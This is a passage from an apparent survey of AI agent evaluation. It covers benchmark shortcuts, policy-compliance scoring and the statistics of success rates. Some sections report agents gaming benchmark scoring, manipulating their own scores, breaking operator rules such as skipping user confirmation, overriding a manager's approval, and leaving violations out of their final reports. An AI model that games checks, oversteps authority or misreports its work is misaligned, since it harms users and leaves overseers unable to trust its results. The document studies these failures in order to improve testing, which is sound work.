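GPT-4o, the best of the 19 models tested, completed 25.0% of the 328 tasks and averaged 32.4% goal-condition success. People completed 97.3% of the tasks. On tasks that involve handling objects, GPT-4o completed only 10.1% and averaged 24.3% goal-condition success. Only 9.6% of its attempts to handle something worked, compared with 96.8% of people's attempts. It often failed because it was in the wrong place or chose the wrong object. The simulator did the walking and grasping, so poor motor control can't explain GPT-4o's failures.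 These results are from early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra now completes household tasks while controlling the robot's joints.

EmbodiedBench uses both levels. Two of its four environments let the agent choose ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object, and the other two require small movements of the robot or its arm. Comparing results from the two pairs can show whether a model that plans well can also control movement, although their tasks also differ. In the 2026 EmbodiedBench challenge, teams could submit either a model or a modified version of the agent software, so a better result could come from either.

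Researchers can also test execution without planning. Behavior-Skill, mentioned by He and colleagues, tests 34 categories of skill by starting the robot partway through a task, at a point where the skill is possible. This shows whether a robot can open a fridge even if it would never have reached the fridge by itself.

Success on separate skills doesn't guarantee success on a whole task. ALFRED tasks have 7.5 steps on average, each using one skill, and Shridhar and colleagues' 2019 model averaged 68% success across step types in familiar rooms. If every step succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete about 5.5% of tasks (0.68^7.5), but it completed 3.7%. A step can also succeed in a way that makes the next one harder, for example if the robot picks up a cup at an angle that prevents it from putting the cup down.

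## Does a passed task show the ability it was meant to test?

Testing a robot's skills one at a time helps explain its failures, but passes need checking too. An agent may reach the goal without using the ability the task was designed to test. It may also break a rule or damage something on the way, which checking only the goal would miss.

### A fixed search order wins ALFWorld

Patrol, as Chen and Chen call the script that won the bowl game, searches in a fixed order taken from the training games and checks only whether the target is there. Yet it won all 134 unseen games, in an average of 9.7 steps. ALFWorld's own hand-written expert, a program that can read facts about the room that players can't see, won only 90.3% of the same games. In the 140 games set in familiar rooms, Patrol won 98.6% and the expert won 83.6%.

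Patrol does well because ALFWorld's rooms have similar layouts and the 50-step limit leaves plenty of time to search. In one of its two losses, a ladle was in an unusual place, the dining table, which came after 27 cabinets in Patrol's search order. Visiting and opening that many cabinets can take 54 steps.

Because a script like this can succeed, a high ALFWorld score shows only that an agent can recognise the target and follow a sensible search order.

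### What the list of allowed commands reveals

An agent may not have to read the description of each place. The trained agents Chen and Chen studied also receive a list of the commands the game will accept at that moment. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list only when the description shows bowl 1 in that cabinet, so an agent can locate the bowl from the list alone.

A second version of Patrol reads only this list, and it also won all 134 unseen games. Chen and Chen then added decoys, so that the list at every place included the option to take the target object, whether or not it was there. The list-reading version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads descriptions still won every game.

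The problem is older than language-model agents. Chen and Chen cite a 2021 experiment by Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht with an agent that played text games. The agent received the valid commands, and it did just as well when meaningless codes replaced the descriptions.

### How trained agents respond

Chen and Chen built a set of tests called LOOKOUT to find out which information agents use. They tested six open models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and four versions that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld with the reinforcement learning methods PPO, GRPO and GiGPO.

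The tests change complete episodes in four ways:

- **Emptied observations:** the agent sees the list of commands but no descriptions.
- **Decoy commands:** the list offers to take the target object at every place.
- **Silent failures:** each command that handles an object has a 30% chance of leaving the room unchanged, and the only sign is the message "Nothing happens".
- **Location hints:** the task names a place where the object is supposed to be, and the hint is either true or false.

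The table gives the four trained agents' success rates on the unseen games.

| Condition | GiGPO, 7B | GiGPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | PPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8% | 79.1% | 60.5% | 50.7% |
| Emptied observations | 74.6% | 52.2% | 18.7% | 25.4% |
| Decoy commands | 83.6% | 61.2% | 49.3% | 42.5% |
| Emptied observations and decoys | 23.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Silent failures | 87.3% | 67.2% | 52.2% | 41.8% |
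| True hint | 99.3% | 91.8% | 77.6% | 73.9% |
| False hint | 64.9% | 61.9% | 38.8% | 34.3% |

The 7B GiGPO agent won about three-quarters of the games without any descriptions, and even more with descriptions and a misleading list, so it can use either source. Its success rate fell sharply, to 23.9%, only when Chen and Chen degraded both. A low score is expected there because little reliable information about the object's location remains. The result is still a useful control because it shows that most of the agent's wins depend on reading at least one of the two sources.

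Agents with similar training can rely on different sources. To measure this, Chen and Chen paused games at 1,376 points, edited what the agent saw and recorded how its next action changed. One edit adds the target object to a place that doesn't hold it, which should make the agent more likely to take it. They define

responsiveness = probability of the relevant action after the edit − its probability before the edit

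and reverse the sign if the edit should make the action less likely. If the chance of taking the bowl rises from 10% to 60%, for example, responsiveness is 0.5. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0.

The 7B GiGPO agent responded more to edits to the description (average responsiveness 0.50) than to edits to the list (0.25). The 1.5B agent, trained with the same method, responded more to edits to the list (0.44) than to edits to the description (0.24). Their ordinary success rates do not show this difference.

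The silent failures show how a good score can hide a weakness. A cleaning task needs three successful commands (take, clean and place). If each command works 70% of the time, a script that never checks the results should complete about 0.7³, or 34%, of such tasks. Patrol's success rate across all types of task was 33.6%. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any command that returned "Nothing happens", Patrol again won every unseen game and needed fewer than two extra steps on average.

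The 7B GiGPO agent repeated a failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. Its success rate fell by only 4.5 points because it usually discovered the problem later, when the game rejected the next command it needed. This added an average of 7.4 steps per game, which the 50-step limit left room for.

False hints did more harm, lowering the agent's success rate by 26.9 points. In every unseen game, the agent went first to the place named in the hint, which is reasonable if the user says the object is there. That visit should waste only a step or two, but the agent often failed to recover after finding that the hint was wrong.

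### How far the LOOKOUT results go

Chen and Chen ran each agent once per game, and the agent always chose its most probable output. All six models are from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family and have at most 7 billion parameters. The results may not apply to much stronger models, or to agents that learned to play without a list of commands.

The agents had also never seen decoys or silent failures in training. A low score could mean that an agent doesn't read descriptions carefully, or that the altered game is unfamiliar. Chen and Chen suggest training an agent on altered games to separate these explanations. If it quickly learned to handle them, lack of practice would be the more likely cause.

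Some alterations test the wrong thing. When Chen and Chen removed the list of commands, every agent lost every game. The 7B GiGPO agent, for example, typed "coffee table 1" when the game required "coffeetable 1". That is a spelling error, so Chen and Chen didn't use this condition to measure perception.

Using the list of available actions is sensible if the finished product will give the agent a reliable one. It becomes a problem when researchers treat an ALFWorld score as evidence about a robot in a real kitchen, where no list would reveal what is in each cabinet.

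### Scripted baselines and altered tasks

Chen and Chen recommend publishing a simple script's score and the agent's score on altered tasks beside every success rate. The script should be the simplest program that might pass without the ability under test, and it should run on the same tasks as the agents, with the same step limit and checker. For ALFWorld, that is a script that searches in a fixed order, and for WebShop, it could be one that buys the first search result.

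If a fixed script that lacks the tested ability scores high, the tasks contain a shortcut. Finding out whether a particular agent uses it requires altered tasks with the shortcut removed. An agent that scores 90% on the original tasks and 88% on the altered ones probably has the ability. One that falls to 20% probably relied on the shortcut, provided the altered tasks are still solvable and not too different from the originals.

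A script can help show that a task's games are solvable. The script Patrol won every unseen game with decoys when it read the descriptions, and every unseen game with silent failures when it repeated failed commands. Impossible games therefore don't explain the agents' losses in those conditions.

A low scripted score is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the shortcuts the script's writer thought of, and a trained agent may find others. But these checks take little computing time. Chen and Chen ran all their tests in 15 to 40 minutes per agent on a single graphics processor.

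### What the checklist found in web benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues, who defined task and outcome validity, turned them into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Several of its items deal with passes that don't show the intended ability. It asks benchmark designers to:

- supply a program that can solve every task, which proves that the tasks are possible;
- investigate odd results in trial runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks (which may be broken) or pass only hard ones (which may contain a shortcut);
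- report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, and a non-AI baseline such as human performance;
- check what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. Six of the ten reported human or other non-AI results, but only GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, reported results for anything like a trivial agent, in its case a search engine.

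τ-bench simulates customer service. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks were meant to test whether an agent could look up a booking and apply the airline's rules, but this agent could do neither.

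WebArena met only four of the ten requirements for task validity. On its impossible tasks, the model that grades answers accepts an empty reply, so an agent can pass without writing "N/A". The forum also limits how often users can post, which could block an agent that was doing the task correctly.

Zhu and colleagues also found a wrong answer that the grading model had marked correct. The task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer was 63 minutes, but the agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. They found that WebArena's scores were inflated by 1.4% to 5.2%.

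In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, the main error lowered scores. Changes to live websites had broken the checks for 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, and one agent's measured success rate there was 28 points too low. The audit covers these benchmarks as they were in 2025, and WebArena now has a corrected version.

### The Berkeley result

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley got near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks, including WebArena, without solving the tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

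The Berkeley team built its agent for this purpose, so the result shows that these benchmarks had a weakness, not that any developer's reported score came from cheating. An agent that tries to complete the tasks may never come across the weakness.

Buntz also cites a 2025 finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that some models had manipulated their own scoring in other tests. To find out whether such manipulation affected a published score, someone has to read the records of the episodes. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark with a public archive of such records. The archive let people assess how much a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

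### Side effects that the goal check misses

An agent that has the ability and uses it honestly may still do harm while completing the task. WebArena and OSWorld both failed the checklist's item on detecting changes to things that should have stayed the same, because their checkers test only the parts of the final state that the task mentions.

*OSGuard* (2026) modifies OSWorld tasks to check for unwanted side effects. One task is to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The modified version adds entries from other sites, which the agent should leave alone. An agent that wipes the whole history passes the original check, since no YouTube entries remain, but fails the new one.

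Another method is to compare the whole database with the expected result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business tasks, such as processing a return or updating an insurance policy. The comparison catches a duplicate support ticket or a change to the wrong customer's order, even if the agent also made the requested change. It requires full access to the system, so it would be hard to use on a live website.

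An agent can break a rule and still reach the correct final state. *PROBE* (2026) describes a user who asks for the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo next Friday. The agent finds a suitable flight, summarises it and books it immediately, although the company's policy requires the user to confirm first. The booking in the database matches the request, so the mistake is visible only in the recorded order of events.

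### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combined task checks and rule checks in one score. Their benchmark has 375 tasks in three business applications, two of them from WebArena, and attaches 3,057 policies to them. The policies cover six areas:

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| User consent | Ask before deleting a customer record |
| Boundaries | A sales assistant may not open financial reports |
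| Strict execution | Don't invent a bank account when filing expenses |
| Hierarchy | Keep a new code project private, even if the user wants it public |
| Security | Ignore instructions hidden in a "Job Title" field |
| Error handling | Report a maintenance message and stop |

The *completion under policy* score counts a task only if the agent completed it and broke none of its policies:

completion under policy = tasks completed with no policy broken / all tasks

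Three agents completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% while following every policy. About 38% of the completed tasks (1 − 15.0/24.3) therefore involved at least one violation.

| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completions that broke no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager's agent | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

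WebVoyager's agent looks the most careful in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough into a task for the policies to apply. A weak agent can look safe because it does little, so readers need the completion rate as well.

The share of tasks that agents completed while obeying every policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one active policy to 7.1% for tasks with the most active policies, while the share completed regardless of policy hardly changed. Obeying several rules at once is evidently harder than obeying each one separately. The average task has about eight policies, so the tasks were probably grouped by the number of policy types rather than the number of individual policies.

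The exact percentages deserve some caution. All three agents used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. The checker for user consent compares the agent's message with a template, so it might fail an agent that asked permission in unexpected words. Violations of consent and strict execution made up 70% of all violations.

### Newer results

More recent agents can do much better at obeying rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests them in simulated customer-management software, and 165 of its tasks include a forbidden action or a record that must not change. Across sixteen sets of results on these tasks, agents broke no checked rule in 91.2% of the 2,640 episodes and passed every check in 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed episodes, the agent broke no checked rule but left some of the work undone or wrong.

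Even if the agents completed the work in all 232 episodes with a violation, those episodes would make up only 11.6% of the 1,996 completions, far below the 38% in Levy and colleagues' test. Better models may explain much of the improvement, but the rules also differ, and a benchmark can detect only the violations its designers wrote checks for.

GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models tested on the embodied household tasks in *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), but in 41% of its episodes it completed the task and also acted unsafely. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, had a higher safety rate. Ranking the models by success alone would put GPT-5 first without showing this difference in safety.

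*IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether an agent deals with dangers that arise during a household task. It has 161 scenarios and 388 risks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), and it checks whether the agent acts in the right order. The order matters because a final state can look safe even if the steps leading to it were dangerous. For example, if an agent puts a tea towel on a hot hob and then turns the hob off, the hob ends up off, as it should be, but the towel could have caught fire.

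IS-Bench found a large gap between how often agents completed tasks and how often they completed them safely. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer but reduced their average success rate by 9.4%. The more capable models did much better when the instructions named the dangers to avoid, so their main weakness was failing to notice dangers on their own.

However, an agent that notices a danger doesn't always avoid it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, describes robot-control agents that had instructions to avoid obstacles but moved them in most episodes. The agents mentioned the obstacles in their written reasoning, then ignored them in their plans.

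The harness can make an agent more likely to break rules. For *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), researchers gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's approval. The agents committed more violations when the harness told them to complete the task and prompted them again whenever they stopped early. They had nearly always seen the rule first, and in most of the episodes that the researchers judged, they had written it down before acting. They often left the violation out of their final reports.

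A prompt that tells an agent to keep going might raise both its success rate and its number of violations. The change would look like an improvement on a test that reports only the success rate.

### Judging whether an agent broke a rule

The checks in *OSGuard* and *CRM-Agent-Bench* work because their designers chose rules that a program can test. Many company policies are harder to apply. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of judging episodes from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Their agreement with human labels on policy compliance ranged from 0.595 to 0.672 on a weighted scale. A rule that labelled every episode "compliant", whatever the evidence, scored 0.688, higher than all of them.

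Giving the strongest model judge the policy document lowered its agreement to 0.460. The human annotators also found the question difficult, agreeing with each other on only 65% to 74% of episodes. The question may have caused some of the disagreement, because a judge has to interpret the policy, work out what the agent should have done and assess the result. The annotators' labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes.

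The researchers suggest turning each clause of a policy into a separate test of events in the record. For the flight booking, the test could be whether the user's confirmation came before the booking command. A clause such as "be helpful" would still need human judgment, and they recommend keeping such clauses separate from those a program can check.

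## How many tasks does a benchmark need?

A success rate depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, even if every task is scored correctly and none has a shortcut. An agent that wins 108 of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games might win 102 or 113 of another 134 games of the same kind. A few dozen tasks can be enough to show that an agent is far better than a weak baseline, but confirming a lead of two percentage points can take thousands.

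### The standard error of a success rate

Let *p* be the success rate that an agent would reach on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Each episode scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average score is *p*. A success is 1 − *p* above this average and a failure is *p* below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

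If the episodes are independent, their variances add up, and the number of successes in *n* episodes has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of successes by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, a distance called the 95% margin. Since *p* is unknown, testers use the measured rate instead.

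| Tasks | Benchmark of this size | Margin at a 50% success rate | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | BEHAVIOR Challenge, one instance per task | 9.8 points | 5.9 points |
| 134 | ALFWorld, unseen games | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| 300 | Online-Mind2Web | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 500 | WebShop | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 812 | WebArena | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The 108 wins give a success rate of 80.6%, with a margin of 6.7 points. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. A margin of one point at a 50% success rate would take about 9,600 tasks, nearly twelve times as many as WebArena has.

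### Scores near 0% or 100%

This formula fails when an agent wins all or nearly all of its games. ALFWorld's smallest category has 17 games. If an agent wins all 17, its measured rate is 100% and the standard error is 0, but an agent with a true rate of 90% would also win all 17 about once in six runs (0.9¹⁷ = 0.17). If an agent wins 16, the formula gives an interval from 83% to 105%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%.

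The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It takes each possible true rate in turn, calculates the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the measured result is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With *r* for the measured rate and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score on n games, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Winning 17 of 17 games is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 82%, and winning 16 of 17 with anything from 73% to 99%. Winning all 134 games raises the lower limit to 97%.

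*WebFactory* (2026), which presents a method for training web agents, gives Wilson intervals for its success rates on 90 live-web tasks. The untrained model's success rate was 20.4% (interval 13.0% to 30.0%), and the trained agent's was 53.4% (43.0% to 63.5%). Since the intervals don't overlap, chance in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for the improvement. A slight overlap, however, wouldn't rule out a statistically convincing difference between the agents.

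People often read too much into scores on small categories. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate for each of ALFWorld's six categories and the average of the six. If every category's rate is 50%, this average has a margin of error of 8.6 points on the unseen games, close to the pooled rate's 8.5. The rate for a single category of 17 games has a margin of 24 points, so a claim that a method is particularly good at one kind of chore usually needs more games to support it.

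### Telling two agents apart

A comparison has more uncertainty than a single score because both rates can be off. If two agents attempt separate random samples of *n* tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

A difference is statistically significant at the usual level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. *Power* is the chance that a test will find a significant difference when the agents really do differ. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that four results in five land above it. Solving for *n* gives

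n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.8, before rounding.

| True success rates | Tasks needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 |

With 134 tasks per agent, a statistical test would detect the difference between success rates of 80% and 90% only about 64% of the time. Finding no significant difference therefore wouldn't show that the agents were equally good.

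Many differences on leaderboards are much smaller than this. WebTactix leads OpAgent on WebArena by 1.6 points, and the margin of error on that difference is 4.3 points if the two sets of results are independent. However, both agents attempted the same 812 tasks, so comparing their results task by task could give a smaller margin.

### Pairing results on the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for nearly every agent, so if two agents attempt different tasks, one may score lower because it happened to get more of the hard ones. Testing both on the same tasks removes much of this chance variation from the comparison.

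Tasks that both agents complete, or that both fail, don't affect the difference between their scores. Let *b* be the number that only the new agent completes and *c* the number that only the old one completes. The difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the old agent completes 160 of 200 tasks and the new one completes 180. The margin depends on how far their successes coincide:

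| Relation between the agents | Both succeed | Only the new one | Only the old one | Neither | Margin on the 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated results | 144 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 6.9 points |
| Mostly the same failures | 156 | 24 | 4 | 16 | 5.0 points |

If the agents' results are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. If the agents mostly fail the same tasks, as in the second row, about 110 tasks rather than 200 are enough for 80% power.

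McNemar's test uses only *b* and *c*. If the agents were equally good, each task on which they differ would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual level. When *b* + *c* is small, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

Huang and colleagues report these counts for ALFWorld as repairs and damage. Kev, one of their fast decision models, won 33 of the 134 games when it saw only the current observation, and 108 when it also had recent history and goals from a planning model. The additions repaired 76 failures and damaged one success, so McNemar's statistic is 75²/77, or about 73. A split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion times.

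Another result from the same paper is harder to judge. Jev, a second decision model, won 63 games when the planner's goals had a small weight and 51 when they had a large one. If the two settings had different outcomes on only 12 games, all in favour of the small weight, a split that extreme would arise by chance about 1 time in 2,000. If they had different outcomes on 68 games, 40 one way and 28 the other, it would arise about 18% of the time. The paper counts games gained and lost only against the version without history or goals, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

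A paired comparison therefore needs the result of each task, not just the totals. Gan and colleagues matched every WebArena result by task number so they could count gains and losses between set-ups. Other researchers can do the same only if papers and leaderboards publish results for each task.

### Similar tasks carry less information

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, an average of 3.4 tasks each. The tasks from one template might be to find the number of orders in different periods. An agent that can't find the sales report will fail all of them, so the failures after the first add little information.

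Let *m* be the number of tasks in each group, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The number of independent tasks that would be equally informative is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of WebArena tasks | Margin at a 50% success rate |
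|---|---|---|
| 0 | 812 | 3.4 points |
| 0.5 | 372 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 241 | 6.3 |

The table treats all templates as equally large, and unequal sizes make the loss somewhat worse.

Repeated instances of one task raise the same issue. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve robot benchmarks, including RoboDojo, which has 42 tabletop tasks. The agent attempted five layouts of each task and, with an extended step limit, succeeded in 81.9% of the 210 episodes. If every episode had the same independent chance of success, the agent should have completed all five layouts on about 15 tasks. It did so on 26 and failed all five on two others.

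The simple formula gives this result a margin of error of 5.2 points, but a calculation based on the 42 task averages gives 8.7 points. The correlation between results on different layouts of the same task comes to about 0.45, so the 210 episodes provide about as much information as 75 independent ones.

The official BEHAVIOR test has 20 instances of each of 100 tasks. The 41.2% success rate that He and colleagues report has a margin of error of 2.2 points if the 2,000 episodes are treated as independent. The margin would be about 6.7 points if instances of a household task were as strongly correlated as RoboDojo's layouts.

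### Resampling whole groups

Testers don't need to know the correlation to correct the interval. They can use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. For grouped tasks, the program draws whole groups:

1. Draw 241 templates at random from WebArena's 241, allowing repeats. Some will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Include every task from each drawn template, as many times as the template appears.
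3. Calculate the success rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

If tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the rates vary more from one draw to the next, and the interval widens automatically. Drawing individual tasks instead would break up these groups and make the interval too narrow.

*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a benchmark in which agents collect facts about 100 fruit-fly genes from scientific papers. One part of the benchmark has 770 facts to find, but the researchers resampled the genes instead of the facts. This makes sense because an agent that misses an important paper may lose several facts about the same gene.

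*WebArena Verified* instead reports an average over templates, with a 95% interval. This gives every template equal weight, as ALFWorld's category average does for categories, so it changes what the score measures as well as its uncertainty.

*WebFactory* has 90 tasks, 30 on each of three platforms. Its intervals describe uncertainty about tasks on those platforms. Resampling the platforms themselves could not reliably show how the agent would do on a fourth, because three groups are too few.

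### AssistantBench's 33 tasks

AssistantBench consists of 214 web tasks that take a person several minutes, such as planning a trip or finding details of a local business. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers maintain, uses only 33 of them. Its *AssistantBench* page lists 15 models run with the same agent software. OpenAI's o3 is first with 38.81% and GPT-5 is second with 35.23%.

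These scores must include partial credit, because 38.81% of 33 tasks isn't a whole number. Scores between 0 and 1 can't vary more than pass-or-fail results with the same average, so the standard error formula still gives an upper bound. For o3, the margin is at most about 17 points. Its lead over GPT-5 amounts to little more than one task, and even its 15-point lead over the fourth-placed model is within the margin for two independent samples. A paired analysis might distinguish some of these models, and the leaderboard has downloadable records of the runs.

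An early version of DeepSeek R1 scored 0.00%, the lowest result in the table. Its true success rate could still be as high as 10%, according to the Wilson formula for 0 successes in 33 tasks.

The error bars on the leaderboard's cost chart show the lowest and highest scores across runs. Every model has only one run, so the bars can't show any uncertainty.

A run on the 33 tasks cost between $2 and $780, depending on the model. At the same cost per task, a run on all 214 tasks would cost about $98 with o3 and $5,060 with the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1 in its High setting. Using all 214 tasks would reduce o3's margin of error to about 6.5 points.

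### GPT-6 Astra's 100 household episodes

Cost was a much bigger constraint for GPT-6 Astra on BEHAVIOR. The study by Cai and colleagues, which reports the SenseNova agent's 37%, ran 100 episodes, one per task. Including preparation, each episode took more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes. About 98% of the tokens were cached input, which is cheap, so the researchers estimate a cost of roughly $1 per million tokens.

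At that price, the 100 episodes cost at least $7,000 and would take about 28 days if run one after another. The official test's 2,000 episodes would cost up to about $140,000 at the same rate, but the total could be lower because the agent would need to study the demonstrations only once per task.

The Wilson interval for 37 successes out of 100 is 28% to 47%. The result is clearly above 14.8%, the best earlier published success rate listed in the study. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra is better or worse than He and colleagues' system, because that system's 41.2% lies inside the interval.

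With only 100 episodes available, testing every task once was a sensible choice. If the researchers had instead tested 20 instances of each of five tasks, then with a correlation of 0.45, the 100 episodes would have provided as much information as about ten independent ones, and the margin would have been around 29 points. The drawback of testing one instance per task is that a single success or failure is very weak evidence of how reliably the agent does that task.

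Small samples can be enough to show large differences. In the same study's tests on physical robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects (Wilson interval 74% to 99%) but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug (0% to 26%). Several attempts took place on the same robot, so each may provide less evidence than an independent attempt would, but picking up objects was still plainly easier for the agent than inserting plugs.

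### Does a fixed benchmark need an interval?

One objection to all these calculations is that there is no sampling error to estimate. Everyone who uses ALFWorld's unseen set runs the same 134 games, and nobody drew them from a larger collection for the test, so they are the whole population.

Survey statistics has a formula that expresses this argument. If a population has *N* tasks and the tester randomly picks *n* of them without repeats, the standard error should be multiplied by

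√((N − n) / (N − 1))

When the tester runs every task, *n* equals *N* and the standard error is 0.

The objection holds for claims about the recorded results. The statements "this agent won 108 of these 134 games in this run" and "it won more of them than the other agent did" are both exact. A company that wants to automate a fixed list of 134 chores could also treat the list as the whole population, but it would still need to know how much results vary between attempts at the same task.

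Most papers claim more than this, for example that a training method makes agents better at household tasks or that one model is a better web agent than another. These claims are about tasks outside the benchmark, which makes the 134 games a sample, whatever the designers intended. ALFWorld's unseen set exists to test whether skills carry over to new rooms, so it would be odd to treat the score as describing only the rooms in that set.

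The right interval for a score depends on which tasks the claim covers. The BEHAVIOR Challenge uses 100 of BEHAVIOR-1K's 1,000 activities. If the claim is about those 100 tasks, the tasks are fixed and only the instances are a sample, so the program should resample instances within each task. This gives a margin of no more than about 2 points on the score of 41.2%. If the claim is about all 1,000 activities, the program should resample whole tasks, and the margin could be three or four times as large. Correcting for having tested a tenth of the activities would reduce that larger margin by only 5%.

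Even this wider interval is valid only if the benchmark's tasks resemble a random sample of the tasks the claim covers. Designers usually choose tasks that they can simulate and check, which introduces a bias that can't be calculated with a formula. The interval is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty in a general claim.

### Testing on a smaller set

If a full run is too expensive, a tester can estimate the score from a subset of tasks. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) used published results from ten agent benchmarks to compare ways of choosing the subset. For Online-Mind2Web, they had the results of 22 agents on 240 tasks. They selected 48 tasks, or 20%, and measured how far each agent's success rate on the subset was from its rate on all 240.

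| How the 48 tasks were chosen | Median error |
|---|---|
| One from each category in turn | 1.7 points |
| At random | 4.8 |
| Closest to a 50% success rate among other agents | 13.6 |
| Longest descriptions | 20.6 |
| Hardest, according to a language model that rated several aspects of difficulty | 26.5 |

The standard error formula, with the finite population correction, predicts the error of a random subset well. For a typical agent in this data, with a success rate of about 36%, it gives an average error of 5.0 points, close to the measured 4.8.

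The category method sorts tasks by features such as subject, type and length, and then takes one task from each category in turn. It had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, it reduced the cost of testing GPT-5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points. But on a set of competitive programming problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. A tester who hasn't run the full benchmark can't know which result to expect. Drawing tasks at random from each category, in proportion to its size, would avoid the bias and keep much of the benefit.

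Choosing hard tasks helps developers find failures to study, but the success rate on those tasks would be a poor estimate of the overall one. On SWE-bench Verified, agents failed 53.0% of the tasks that a language model had rated hardest, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen ones, so a developer would find nearly twice as many failures for the same money.

A subset of medium-difficulty tasks is meant for ranking agents. A task that every agent passes, or that every agent fails, doesn't help to separate them, just as it adds nothing to *b* or *c* in McNemar's test. But difficulty depends on which agents have already attempted the tasks. A much stronger agent may pass nearly all of them, and the subset would then be of little use for comparing it with other strong agents.

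A smaller set also has a larger margin of error. At a 50% success rate, the margin is 8.4 points for the 137-task version of WebArena Verified's Hard subset and 3.4 points for all 812 tasks.

Removing tasks for good reasons can still change what a score means. For the navigation benchmark LHPR-VLN, Cai and colleagues kept only the 114 of 205 test episodes in which every target was visible somewhere along the reference route. The episodes they removed may have been unfair to the agent, but their success rate of 21.1% now describes a different set of tasks from a score on all 205. They published the list of episodes they kept, so other researchers can test agents on the same ones.

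## How much does the score change when the same agent is run again?

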